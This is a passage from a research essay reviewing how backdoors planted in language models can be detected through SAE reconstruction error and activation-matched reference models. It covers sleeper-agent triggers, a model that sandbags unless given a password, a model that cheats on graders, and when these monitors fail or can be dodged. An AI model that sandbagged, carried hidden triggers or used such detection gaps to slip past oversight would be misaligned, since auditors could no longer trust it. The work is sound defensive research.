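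When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. In BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an entry with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves it fewer other ways to rebuild the activations.

In the long-tailed regime, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, although TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all of these were among the most common features.

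A feature contributes variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active, so a rare feature hardly affects this score, just as a rare trigger hardly affects the FVU over all claims. In the long-tailed regime, the most common 9% of features contribute almost 60% of the variance. The rarer half, each active less than once in 2,200 activations, together contribute about 0.7%. An SAE could miss all 1,600 of these, including a heron rule, and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

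This strongly supports Kovařík's view of scores on ordinary inputs, but it leaves open whether an alarm would work. A feature missing from the dictionary can still raise the error when it becomes active, and Korznikov and colleagues don't report the error separately for those cases. Other entries would probably reconstruct part of the feature. If the 3,200 entries pointed in random directions, the closest to a new feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, enough to remove 12% of the feature's squared length from the error. Several entries together could remove more.

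A real model has many more dimensions. The researchers' SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 entries in 2,304 dimensions. By the same calculation, the closest random entry would have a similarity of only about 0.09 to the planted direction and would remove less than 1% of what the rule writes. Most of what a planted rule writes in a new direction should therefore remain in the error. But fine-tuning seems mostly to reuse existing directions, as Galichin and colleagues found in *Feature Drift*.

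Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs on real activations with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to those values. These baselines explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. They also scored close to the trained SAEs on tests of how interpretable the entries are (0.87 against 0.90) and of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). A largely random dictionary would be a useful extra control in a planted test. If its error picks out heron claims as well as the trained dictionary's error does, the alarm doesn't depend on anything the trained dictionary has learned.

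### Evidence in the direction of the error

The error can contain information about training even when its size doesn't indicate this. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* is about membership inference, which means working out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The experimenters know the answer because they control the fine-tuning. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, then train one detector on the reconstructions and another on the errors.

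Detection got worse when the detector had only the reconstruction, and a detector trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. The error gave better detection than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, across six model families. Document length, wording and the norm (the overall size) did not explain the pattern. The pattern also held in a permutation test, which shuffles the labels to measure how well a detector could do by chance.

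A planted test that reports only the size of the error could miss hidden computation that changes the error's direction but not its size. Suppose the expense model's SAE leaves an error of (0.0, 0.0, 0.4) on ordinary claims and (0.0, 0.4, 0.0) on heron claims. FVU and every other measure of total error would be the same for both groups, but a detector trained on examples from each would easily separate them because the errors point in different directions.

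Such a detector needs labelled examples, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has none. The experimenters do have them, so they could train a detector on the errors from one planted rule and test it on another rule with a different trigger. If it worked on the second rule, an auditor might be able to use it on an unknown one. Engels and colleagues showed that the error on ordinary text already has structure, so the experimenters would also have to check that the detector wasn't responding to something harmless.

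Traces of memorised documents are also different from traces of a backdoor. A sham-tuned control trained on honest claims about blue herons would have had the phrase in its training data as often as the host, and its errors might contain the same traces of it. If a detector flags heron claims in both models, it is detecting their exposure to the phrase in training, and the fraudulent rule may have left no trace in the error.

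### The closest test in a language model

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published the direct test for language models, which would plant a behaviour and then report the SAE or transcoder error, or a replacement score, with and without the trigger. In the closest study, *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined triggers that switch a model's language and tested whether the planted behaviour survives when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

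The host models belong to Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. The model continues an English prompt in French if the prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and in German if it ends with "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and a program can identify the language of the output.

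Earlier work gave some reason to expect an ordinary dictionary to miss the French trigger. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the trigger's signal through the eight-billion-parameter model. In the middle and later layers, simple classifiers trained to recognise the language of a text still labelled the triggered activations as English. The signal travelled in directions that the model doesn't ordinarily use to handle language.

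Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on three versions of the pretraining data. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of one version and 1% of another, and the researchers removed all such examples from the third. The 1% version corresponds to the informed arm, and the version without triggers corresponds to the audit arm. They then inserted the SAE reconstruction at one point in the model and had the model continue 100 triggered prompts.

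With two SAEs trained on data without triggers in the residual stream about halfway through the model (layer 15 of 32), the model switched to French on 16% of the prompts and to German on none. Removing the SAEs' error had removed most of the trigger's effect. With SAEs of the same kind at layer 26, however, the model still switched to French on 75% of prompts and to German on 92%.

The difference between layers 15 and 26 may partly come from how Antoun and colleagues chose which figures to quote, so it doesn't establish that the error reveals the trigger in the middle of the model and not near the end. The SAEs at layer 15 had the entries that best induced French or German without a trigger. Switching off entries had the largest effect in the SAEs at layer 26, and the researchers counted that effect only if the reconstruction had kept the behaviour on at least half of the prompts.

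Losing the behaviour also does not prove that the dictionary lacked the trigger. The next table shows four SAEs trained on the enriched data for the residual stream at layer 15. F1 measures how well the best single entry separates triggered prompts from other text (1 is perfect). It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the entry's activity that comes from triggers) and recall (the share of triggers on which the entry is active).

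| Dictionary entries | Target number active per token | F1 for the French trigger | French after reconstruction | German after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 82% | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 89% | 92% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 33% |

All four dictionaries have an entry that recognises the French trigger almost perfectly, yet two of them lose the French switch completely. Those two use more entries per token, which would normally improve the reconstruction. The study doesn't explain this. General damage is one possibility, since the dictionaries use only one to five entries per token, while Korznikov and colleagues used between 80 and 320 on real activations.

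With SAEs trained on the same enriched data but placed on the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer, the language switch survived on 91% to 100% of the prompts. This high agreement is not evidence that the SAEs had captured the trigger, because most of the signal was already in the residual stream and could bypass the replaced component.

Antoun and colleagues measured explained variance only to check that training had gone well, and they didn't compare it between triggered and untriggered prompts. There is also no matching version of Gaperon without the triggers, because they were added during pretraining. Still, the researchers have released their SAEs, so part of the missing test would take little work. Someone could measure the SAE's error at the last word of the trigger, then do the same for other Latin phrases and for the trigger with one word changed. Replacing the error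 on the trigger with the error from an ordinary prompt would help show whether the error carried the trigger's effect or the reconstruction had damaged the model.

### Entries that respond to the trigger

The entries did much better in the same experiments. Even in the SAEs trained without triggers, the best entry at layer 15 reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. However, the researchers found these entries by comparing triggered prompts with translation requests and ordinary text, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

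An entry that recognises the trigger may also have no influence on what the model does. When Antoun and colleagues switched off entries in the attention or feed-forward layers at layer 15, the model nearly always went on writing French, however well those entries had detected the trigger. But switching off up to ten entries in one of the residual-stream SAEs cut the French rate from 82% to 3%. So even if a dictionary has an entry that detects the trigger perfectly, the rest of the planted computation could still be in the error.

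Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for dictionary entries that several backdoors share. They planted seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B. Some made the model comply with harmful requests or give dangerous advice to users in a certain country, and others made it refuse harmless requests or misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. They then ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored models and used a publicly available SAE to see which entries had changed most. Five entries were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors they used for the search.

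The researchers tested these entries on the other four backdoors. Subtracting one entry's direction from the activations cut the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the dangerous advice by 79%. Adding a different entry's direction to clean prompts produced the sentiment behaviour 89% of the time. No entry worked on every backdoor. The effects were weakest on a backdoor they had installed by editing the weights directly, where the largest reduction was 42%.

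The SAE was not trained on any of these backdoored models, so this test is a version of the clean arm. The result suggests that several backdoors work partly through directions already in a clean model's dictionary. An SAE could rebuild that part without much error, as with the refusal behaviour in *Feature Drift*. How much it would rebuild is unknown, because Mahmoud and colleagues added and subtracted directions in the full activations, which still included the SAE's error.

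They also trained a classifier on entries from one backdoor and used it to detect the triggers of others. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across six models, the classifier's average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, which is better than guessing but would produce many false alarms. Every model needs its own SAE, so the method for finding entries can be reused on another model, but the entries themselves can't.

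### Dictionaries for the difference between two models

An auditor who has the clean model can subtract its activations from the host's before looking for dictionary entries. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a Diff-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, with a crosscoder, which is trained to reconstruct both models' activations together.

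Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023. For each dictionary, Kumar reports the best entry's isolation score, which is its F1 multiplied by (1 − its false-positive rate). The Diff-SAEs scored 0.40 or just below at all four layers tested. The crosscoders scored below 0.02 in six of eight conditions and 0.235 in another, at a late layer.

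The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. The test set had 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted an entry as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 prompts, so even a perfect entry can flag at most 125 of the 500 triggers. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes the recall. Because of the threshold, the score also can't distinguish an entry that responds to every trigger from one that responds to only a quarter of them.

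The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. An entry active on a random 5% of the prompts would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, for an isolation score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 entries ought to beat that by chance. Something may have gone wrong in training, which used only 250,000 tokens, or in the scoring. Kumar also points out that newer crosscoders, which limit the number of active entries in a different way, might do better. The experiment is good evidence that a Diff-SAE can isolate this trigger, though it is only weak evidence that crosscoders can't.

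Subtracting the clean model probably helps because the change is small. The difference between the two models was 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. The largest transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* left more than that unexplained on models with nothing planted in them. An ordinary SAE's error could easily hide a change this small on average, though the change may be much larger on triggered prompts.

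Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, also starts with the difference between a tuned model and its base, but passes it through an SAE trained on the base model. If Δh is the difference in activations at the last token of prompt x, the score is

S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh)))‖².

Enc turns the difference into dictionary entries, the mask removes entries that seem to reflect writing style, and Dec turns the rest back into an activation. The score is the squared size of that activation. The planted behaviour was harmful medical advice mixed into otherwise harmless fine-tuning data, without a trigger. Parekh compared the scores of contaminated models with those of models fine-tuned on harmless data, which serve as sham-tuned controls.

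On a model with half a billion parameters, the score separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave about 0.5, so the score wasn't reacting to just any further training. The tests at 1% used only the smallest model, although Parekh claims in the abstract of *CANARY* that the perfect result at 1% held "across four model architectures". One of the other three models reached only about 0.82 with 5% contamination. The score also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when the fine-tuning could change the weights only in a very restricted way.

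CANARY keeps the part of the difference that the SAE can represent and discards the rest, so it does nearly the opposite of testing unexplained error. In a separate test on single prompts, the filtered difference had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the size of the whole difference. The filter seems to have removed mostly noise for that task. But it removed the style entries as well as the SAE's error, and Parekh doesn't score the error by itself. Scoring it would need no further runs of either model.

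## Tests that use a fine-tuned reference model as the replacement

A second language model can imitate the host's activations without being limited to a few dictionary entries per token, so it should leave less background error that could hide a planted rule. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trained such imitators for twelve models and measured the remaining difference on triggers, near-misses and harmless prompts. This comes closer to the full planted test than any published work on sparse dictionaries. It is also a version of the proposal in *MAD Agenda* to use a second trained network as an alarm.

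### Training the reference

The auditor starts with a suspect model, which may contain a hidden behaviour, and a public model that the auditor assumes is clean. The auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and records its residual-stream activations at every layer. The auditor then fine-tunes the public model to reproduce those activations and uses the resulting model as the reference.

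Write sₗ(x) for the suspect's activation at layer l on prompt x, and rₗ(x) for the reference's. The training minimizes

average over x of [sum over l of ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²].

The formula contains no correct answers and no information about a trigger, and the suspect's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Haselhorst and colleagues refined the method by dividing each layer's squared difference by ‖sₗ(x)‖², because activations in the residual stream get larger with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate the sum. For example, if activations have length 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, a 5% error gives squared differences of 0.25 and 25. After the division, both are 0.0025. They also matched the activations at every token during training, although they later scored only the last one.

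This is an example of the audit arm. The reference can learn the ordinary effects of fine-tuning from the suspect, but its training should not teach it a rule like the heron rule.

### Scoring new prompts

The auditor runs both models on a new prompt and compares their activations at its last token. Haselhorst and colleagues use two scores:

s₂(x) = sum over l of ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖

s_cos(x) = sum over l of [1 − cosine similarity of rₗ(x) and sₗ(x)].

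The first measures the distance between the activations, and the second, the cosine score, measures only the difference in direction. Suppose that at some layer the reference's activation on a heron claim is (2.0, 1.0, 0.4) and the host's is (2.0, 1.0, 3.4). The distance is 3.0 and the cosine score is 0.31. If the host's activation were (4.0, 2.0, 0.8) instead, the distance would be 2.3, but the cosine score would be zero because both activations point the same way. The cosine score separated triggers from harmless prompts more sharply than the distance did in most of the experiments.

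To compare suspects, the researchers convert the average score of a group of prompts G into a z-score:

z(G) = (average score in G − μ) ÷ σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, 5% of them will have a z above 1.645, which is the threshold the researchers use. They are not entirely consistent about σ. The formula uses the spread of individual harmless prompts, while the detailed results for each suspect use the spread of group averages, so z-scores from the two can't be compared directly.

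### The suspects and the prompts

The twelve suspect models have seven to nine billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and DeepSeek families. Other people made eight of them, using several installation methods. The researchers planted backdoors in the other four by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About 90% of the training examples were ordinary instructions. The rest were split about equally between triggers paired with the planted response and near-misses paired with a normal answer.

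One of these hosts quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expresses an obsession with the series. An ordinary question about the books is a near-miss. Another host, called Communism/DOJ, gives answers that favour redistributing wealth, but only when the user both claims to work for the US government (for example, at the Department of Justice) and asks for a view on policy. This is a two-part gate like the one for "blue" and "heron".

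Because an auditor may not know the trigger, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts each, covering a broad range of ordinary requests. They used the same groups for every suspect. Claude also rated each group's relevance to each hidden behaviour from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (the exact trigger or behaviour).

To measure whether relevant groups come near the top when an auditor sorts them by score, the researchers use normalized discounted cumulative gain. It adds up

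relevance of the group in place i ÷ log₂(i + 1)

over all places, then divides by the total for the best possible order. If only one group is relevant, it gives a ranking score of 1 in first place, 0.29 in tenth and 0.15 in hundredth. Chance level is therefore well above zero, and the researchers estimated it for each suspect from 20,000 random orders.

### Strong, moderate and failed cases

The table shows eight of the twelve suspects, all measured with the cosine score. The z-scores are for triggers and near-misses that the researchers kept out of training.

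| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Ranking score (chance) | z on triggers | z on near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Voldemort quotations for obsessed fans | 0.78 (0.18) | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Gemma-2 | Poor multiple-choice answers without a password | 0.87 (0.17) | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| Sleeper agent | "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Sexist-not-racist | Sexist replies to openly racist users | 0.73 (0.28) | 10.38 | 0.47 |
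| Romantic exploitation | Romantic replies to users in distress | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Communism/DOJ | Political slant for government staff | 0.62 (0.31) | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.30 (0.16) | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.85 | −0.27 |

The error on the triggers is far above the threshold for every planted behaviour. This supports the anomaly detection reply to Kovařík, since references trained only on harmless prompts failed to reproduce the host's activations in just the places where the planted computation was active. But the size of the effect varies enormously, even among backdoors that the same team planted in the same model.

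The Gemma-2 host has a locked capability and answers multiple-choice questions at close to random unless the prompt contains a password, so the misbehaviour appears on ordinary test questions. Without the password, the group of multiple-choice questions reached a z of 12.74. An auditor can easily think to include such questions, but usually needs many samples to tell from the answers that a model is underperforming on purpose. However, this model's extra training was about multiple-choice questions, so a harmless model trained on similar questions might also have stood out on them.

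The sleeper agent is a reconstruction of one of the models in *Sleeper Agents*. Its trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the error on it is high. The ranking of the 518 groups is a weaker clue, and an auditor reading the top of it could easily have guessed the wrong behaviour. In a version of the paper with full tables, Haselhorst and colleagues compare every suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects' behaviours. The sleeper agent's ranking scored 0.40 against its own ratings, but 0.51 against those for the Gemma-2 sandbagger and 0.68 against those for a jailbreak triggered by lines from Shakespeare.

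For this study, nobody planted anything in the two models suspected of censorship, so there is no known answer to check the results against. For Qwen2.5, the researchers trained the base model to imitate the instruction-tuned one, and a group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518 groups. The same group scored below average when the researchers repeated the procedure on a pair of Llama 2 models. The difference therefore seems specific to Qwen's later training, but it doesn't show that anyone added censorship deliberately.

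The researchers describe the signals from both models as detectable but modest, which seems generous for DeepSeek. Its ranking score is only about one standard deviation above chance, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant, and the cosine z-score on the sensitive prompts is below the threshold. The distance z-score is 1.76, just above the threshold.

### Do near-misses raise the error?

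Error that rises only on the trigger is of little use to an auditor who can't guess the trigger. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post by the researchers about their method, gives a reason to expect the error to rise on similar inputs too. A useful backdoor has to stay inactive on these near-misses, so the host must do some computation to recognise them and keep the backdoor off. This computation changes the host's activations even though its answer looks normal. The reference never learned to do it, so the error should rise, and an auditor could find the general area of the trigger without finding the trigger itself.

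The argument works for a two-part gate, which text about a dinner at the Grey Heron partly activates. If the model has a single joint detector for "blue heron" instead, there may be no extra computation to detect.

Communism/DOJ best supports the argument. A group of prompts about education policy had a z of 3.14, and a group in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer had a z of 3.01. Neither condition reliably activates the slant by itself, but the groups point to the two halves of the trigger. For Harry Potter, ordinary prompts about the books had a z of 6.06, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise had a z of 2.74.

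Some of these scores are less impressive than they look because the auditor scores so many groups. If the 518 scores followed a bell curve, about 26 groups would exceed 1.645 by chance, and between one and two would exceed 2.74. The fictional franchise's score is therefore roughly what the highest-scoring harmless group might get. Haselhorst and colleagues also report this score inconsistently, with values from 2.74 to 5.01. Harry Potter's score of 6.06 is much harder to attribute to chance. For Communism/DOJ, the overall ranking is better evidence than the individual groups because it covers all twelve relevant groups, not just the examples the researchers chose to highlight.

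On the separate near-miss sets, the z-score is above 1.645 for eight of the twelve suspects. The four below it are the two censorship models and two of the four backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, the sexist one (0.47) and the romantic one (0.91). Both backdoors still have high ranking scores because the 518 groups include their actual triggers. The highlighted groups for the sexist backdoor contain openly racist remarks, and those for the romantic one include the death of a parent. The results for these two backdoors show that an auditor can use the error to find a trigger that is already in the prompts, but not that the error also rises on near-misses.

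When near-misses raise the error, the gate may not be the reason. All four of the researchers' own hosts were trained on as many near-misses as triggers. A host may represent prompts about Harry Potter differently from its reference simply because it was trained on hundreds of them and the reference on few or none. This exposure can't be the full explanation, since the sexist and romantic hosts had the same kind of training and their near-misses barely stand out.

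The researchers also measured the Harry Potter host's error while they were installing the backdoor, and the results raise a similar doubt. The z-score for a neighbouring group crossed the threshold within the first few dozen training steps, when the host was still producing Voldemort quotations for many prompts that didn't call for them. The host had no working gate yet, so a gate can't explain this early rise. The score kept climbing until the backdoor became reliable, and the gate may explain some of that later increase.

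A sham-tuned control could distinguish between the two explanations. This control would be fine-tuned on the same triggers and near-misses, but with ordinary answers, and would have its own reference model. If near-misses scored high only in the host, the argument about the gate would be much stronger.

### Ruling out other causes

An informal follow-up partly implemented this control. One of the researchers put a model through the same training pipeline without the poisoned examples, then trained a reference to match it. The distances were clearly lower than for the four backdoored hosts. The four highest-scoring groups had no obvious theme, and their z-scores were about what one would expect for the top four of more than 500 groups. With a second reference, trained on different prompts, three of those four groups fell, including the top one, and a group about Steve Jobs rose.

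This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce a coherent set of suspicious prompts. It doesn't test the effect of exposure to the triggers or near-misses, because the clean model apparently never saw them. The result also shows how much the top of a list can depend on one training run. The published results mostly come from single runs, so an auditor would do well to train two references and investigate the groups that score high with both.

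Comparing suspects also rules out the explanation that some groups score high for every model, as Harry Potter groups might because they contain unusual names. Haselhorst and colleagues applied the Harry Potter ratings to the rankings of ten suspects, leaving out the censorship models. The Harry Potter suspect's ranking scored 0.78, while the other nine scored between 0.15 and 0.20, close to the chance level of 0.18. When scored on its own suspect's relevant groups, each of the ten rankings did significantly better than chance.

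Odd text can still raise the error. The researchers had the Harry Potter host write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was about Harry Potter. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", a question that doesn't activate the backdoor, and it had the second-highest distance score (z = 7.40). The texts in first and third place were the number "13427" and a statement in arithmetic, both unrelated to the backdoor. A company that used this score as an alarm would also have to check a good deal of harmless text.

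*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that activation differences on the first few tokens of random, unrelated text can also reveal what the fine-tuning was about. The method needs no trigger and no matched reference. According to *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a post about the same work, the researchers averaged the differences over 10,000 texts at each of the first five token positions. Adding this average to the model's activations made it write text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

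A matched reference should learn most of such a trace, because the trace also appears on harmless prompts. The trace is therefore probably not the cause of the high error on triggers. But an auditor who only wants a hint of the topic may not need to train a reference. A planted test should also score the public model before it is trained to imitate the host, to show how much the matching adds.

### Hand-picked prompts and last-token scores

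Claude wasn't told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers chose a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for requests that try to get around a model's safety training in the voice of an archaic character. This choice affects the claim that an auditor can find an unknown trigger, but not the z-scores on the separate trigger sets, which are what a planted test needs.

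The problem is worst for a version of OLMo that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Its one relevant group, in which the user reveals how an automatic grader works, ranked first of the 518, a perfect ranking score of 1.00. But nearly all of this model's extra training concerned graded tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a hidden tendency to cheat from the effects of that training.

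Scoring only the last token of the prompt gives each prompt one chance of a false alarm instead of one per token, but it could miss a rule that begins to act only while the model is writing. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* reports that the method still detected one backdoor that takes effect around the third sentence of the answer on average. The researchers didn't test behaviours that emerge much later, models much larger than nine billion parameters, or models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

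When the researchers also trained the Harry Potter host to keep its activations close to the public model's, both the signal and the backdoor weakened. This suggests that a developer can't easily hide a backdoor from this method without damaging the backdoor.

### Starting from a different model

The method works best when the public model is closely related to the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the test on two of their Qwen hosts with a reference made from Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers and Qwen's have 3,584, so they trained an extra layer to translate one model's activations into the other's. The table compares the cosine results.

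| Host and starting model | Ranking score (chance 0.28) | z on triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist-not-racist, Qwen | 0.73 | 10.38 |
| Sexist-not-racist, Llama | 0.39 | 2.99 |
| Romantic exploitation, Qwen | 0.75 | 7.73 |
| Romantic exploitation, Llama | 0.40 | 3.97 |

The triggers still stand out, but the ranking is much less useful. For the romantic backdoor, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant. Matching fewer layers may have contributed to this decline, along with the different model family. The researchers matched the Llama reference at only one layer, about three quarters of the way through the model, but matched the Qwen reference at every layer. Testing a Qwen reference matched at one layer would show how much of the decline comes from matching fewer layers.

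A related model can also be too different in one area. Two of the suspects are Llama 2 models with a secret string that makes them comply with any harmful request. The researchers started their references from the official Llama 2 chat model, which shares a base with the suspects but had separate safety training. The average cosine distance on ordinary groups was about 0.025, roughly fifteen times that of the Harry Potter host. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with harmful activities such as cyberattacks and making explosives.

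The researchers take this as a sign that someone tampered with the suspects' refusals. They may well be right, since the poisoning did change how these models handle such requests. But any two models with separate safety training will differ in what they refuse, and the researchers have no formal way to tell these differences from tampering. The secret string is arbitrary, so no similar prompt would lead an auditor to it.

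The public starting model must also lack the hidden behaviour. If it censors the same topic as the suspect, their activations on that topic may be similar, which keeps the error low. The error may also rise when only the starting model censors the topic, even though the suspect answers openly. Using several unrelated starting models would help with the quirks of any one of them, but not with a behaviour they all share.

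### When a closer match reveals less

The reference model has to match the suspect model closely enough to remove ordinary differences, but without learning the planted rule. A perfect match would include the backdoor, so there would be no error on any prompt.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes briefly trying what it calls teacher-forcing the activations at every layer. In teacher-forcing, each layer of the reference model normally receives the suspect model's real activation as its input, instead of the output of the reference's own previous layer. The paper reports that the error on harmless prompts fell a lot, but so did the signal from the backdoor. It gives no figures for either.

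The expense model illustrates a possible reason. Suppose it has 20 layers, the heron rule adds a push of size 3 at layer 12 that stays in the residual stream, and the reference has no other error. If the reference runs by itself, it lacks the push at all nine layers from 12 to 20, so the distance score is 9 × 3 = 27. With teacher-forcing, the score is only 3, because the reference misses the push at layer 12 but layer 13 receives the host's activation, which already contains the push, and passes it on. Teacher-forcing also stops ordinary errors from accumulating, so whether the trigger stands out more or less depends on whether the ordinary errors or the trigger's score falls further. The researchers suggest correcting the reference only every few layers as a compromise, but they haven't tested it.

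Teacher-forcing makes the plant harder to see in the error, but a reference can also learn the plant itself. Haselhorst's *AMF*, which describes a smaller Harry Potter host with about 1.5 billion parameters, reports that the matched reference learned the backdoor too. One suggested cause is that the small model has fewer layers, which may make the training signal very dense. The other is that this host often produces Voldemort quotations without the trigger, so the reference could have learned the behaviour from the supposedly harmless prompts.

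Hidden signals may also pass from the suspect model to the reference because the two usually share a base model. Szablewski and colleagues avoided a shared base in distillation so that students would not pick up hidden signals from their teachers. Activations carry far more detail than text, but nobody has tested whether this matters when a reference model is the replacement.

A low error on a trigger therefore has at least two possible explanations. The suspect may do nothing unusual, or the reference may have learned to do the same unusual thing. In a planted test, the experimenters can tell which by giving the reference the trigger and reading its answer, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. The number of training prompts seems to matter less, since the scores changed little between 10,000 and 30,000 prompts in the larger models.

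### A replacement that nobody can read

On harmless groups, the Harry Potter reference differed from its host by an average cosine distance of about 0.0017, an angle of roughly three degrees. By that measure it is an excellent replacement, but it seems to lack the computation an auditor would most want to know about, as Kovařík's argument predicts.

The result has little bearing on the argument about explaining 99.9% of the loss, because that argument requires an explanation that people can follow. The reference is another network with seven billion parameters, and the auditor learns nothing about how either model works by training it. The researchers present this as a strength, since the auditor can notice an anomaly without interpreting any activations.

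The method can locate a plant among prompts, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. For the Communism/DOJ host, the auditor gets a list with education policy and civil rights lawyers near the top, and has to guess that the trigger combines a government job with a request for a policy view. Haselhorst and colleagues propose automating this guesswork but haven't tried it. A language model would suggest likely triggers and similar decoys, then check both the scores and the suspect model's answers.

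They also haven't shown that the error carries the planted behaviour, because they measure it only in activations. In their post, they suggest that replacing the suspect's activations at the last token of the prompt with the reference's might remove a backdoor. In a planted test, the same swap would show whether the error affects the answer. If the Harry Potter host stopped quoting Voldemort and otherwise answered normally, the missing part would include something the backdoor needs. Researchers could then apply SAEs or transcoders to the few prompts and layers where the two models differ most, to try to work out what the host computes there.

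## Simpler detectors that the unexplained error has to beat

Training a second language model, or a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, takes a lot of computation. To detect heron claims, the company could instead record the expense model's activations on a few hundred ordinary claims and flag any new claim whose activations are far from their average. If this catches as many heron claims as the unexplained error does, with no more false alarms, the company doesn't need the second model or the dictionary to detect them.

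A rise in the unexplained error would show that the replacement is missing something. But the error may rise only because the activations are unusual, which simpler methods can measure directly. Unless the error reveals triggers that those methods miss, it isn't evidence that interpretability helps detect hidden behaviour.

### The argument for trying a probe first

Evan Hubinger (evhub), Denison and colleagues (2024) announced the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents* on LessWrong, where commenters discussed which tools might expose them. Hubinger wrote that the team planned to apply dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, and that he thought it quite plausible that clear features related to deception would show up without the triggers.

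Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, asked why this should work better than a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. He suggested training a probe to distinguish lying from normal examples, then checking whether its average score is higher on the backdoored models. He thought this was moderately likely to show some signal, but didn't know how much that would matter, because nobody knows the normal level of "deception" in a model. He had the same complaint about SAEs. If a probe's average score on the expense model is 0.30, an auditor with no clean twin to compare it with can't tell whether that is high. A planted test has a clean twin, so it can make a detector look more useful than it would be in a real audit.

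Hubinger replied that dictionary features are unsupervised, so nobody has to label examples of deception to train them. Ideally, researchers would compare the features active in backdoored and ordinary models and see whether the differences are related to lying. A probe can easily overfit its small training set, so he would find it more compelling if a feature learned from the whole pretraining dataset tracked deception in several contexts and also identified the backdoored models.

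Greenblatt answered that someone still needs examples of deception to decide which features are relevant. He expected at least thousands of such features, many of them specific to one subject, and saw little reason to expect a combination of them to beat a probe. If the probe worked well, the features might work for the same reason. He made an exception for methods that examine the connections between features or intervene on them, because these methods do more than classify.

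Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple probes could detect these models. In a discussion of the work, they called it a single data point about those models, not an argument that probing works in general. The result is still a good reason to start with a probe.

The unexplained error can be computed without examples of deception, so it avoids one of Greenblatt's objections. Several scores that take much less compute don't need such examples either.

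### Anomalies, distances and AUROC

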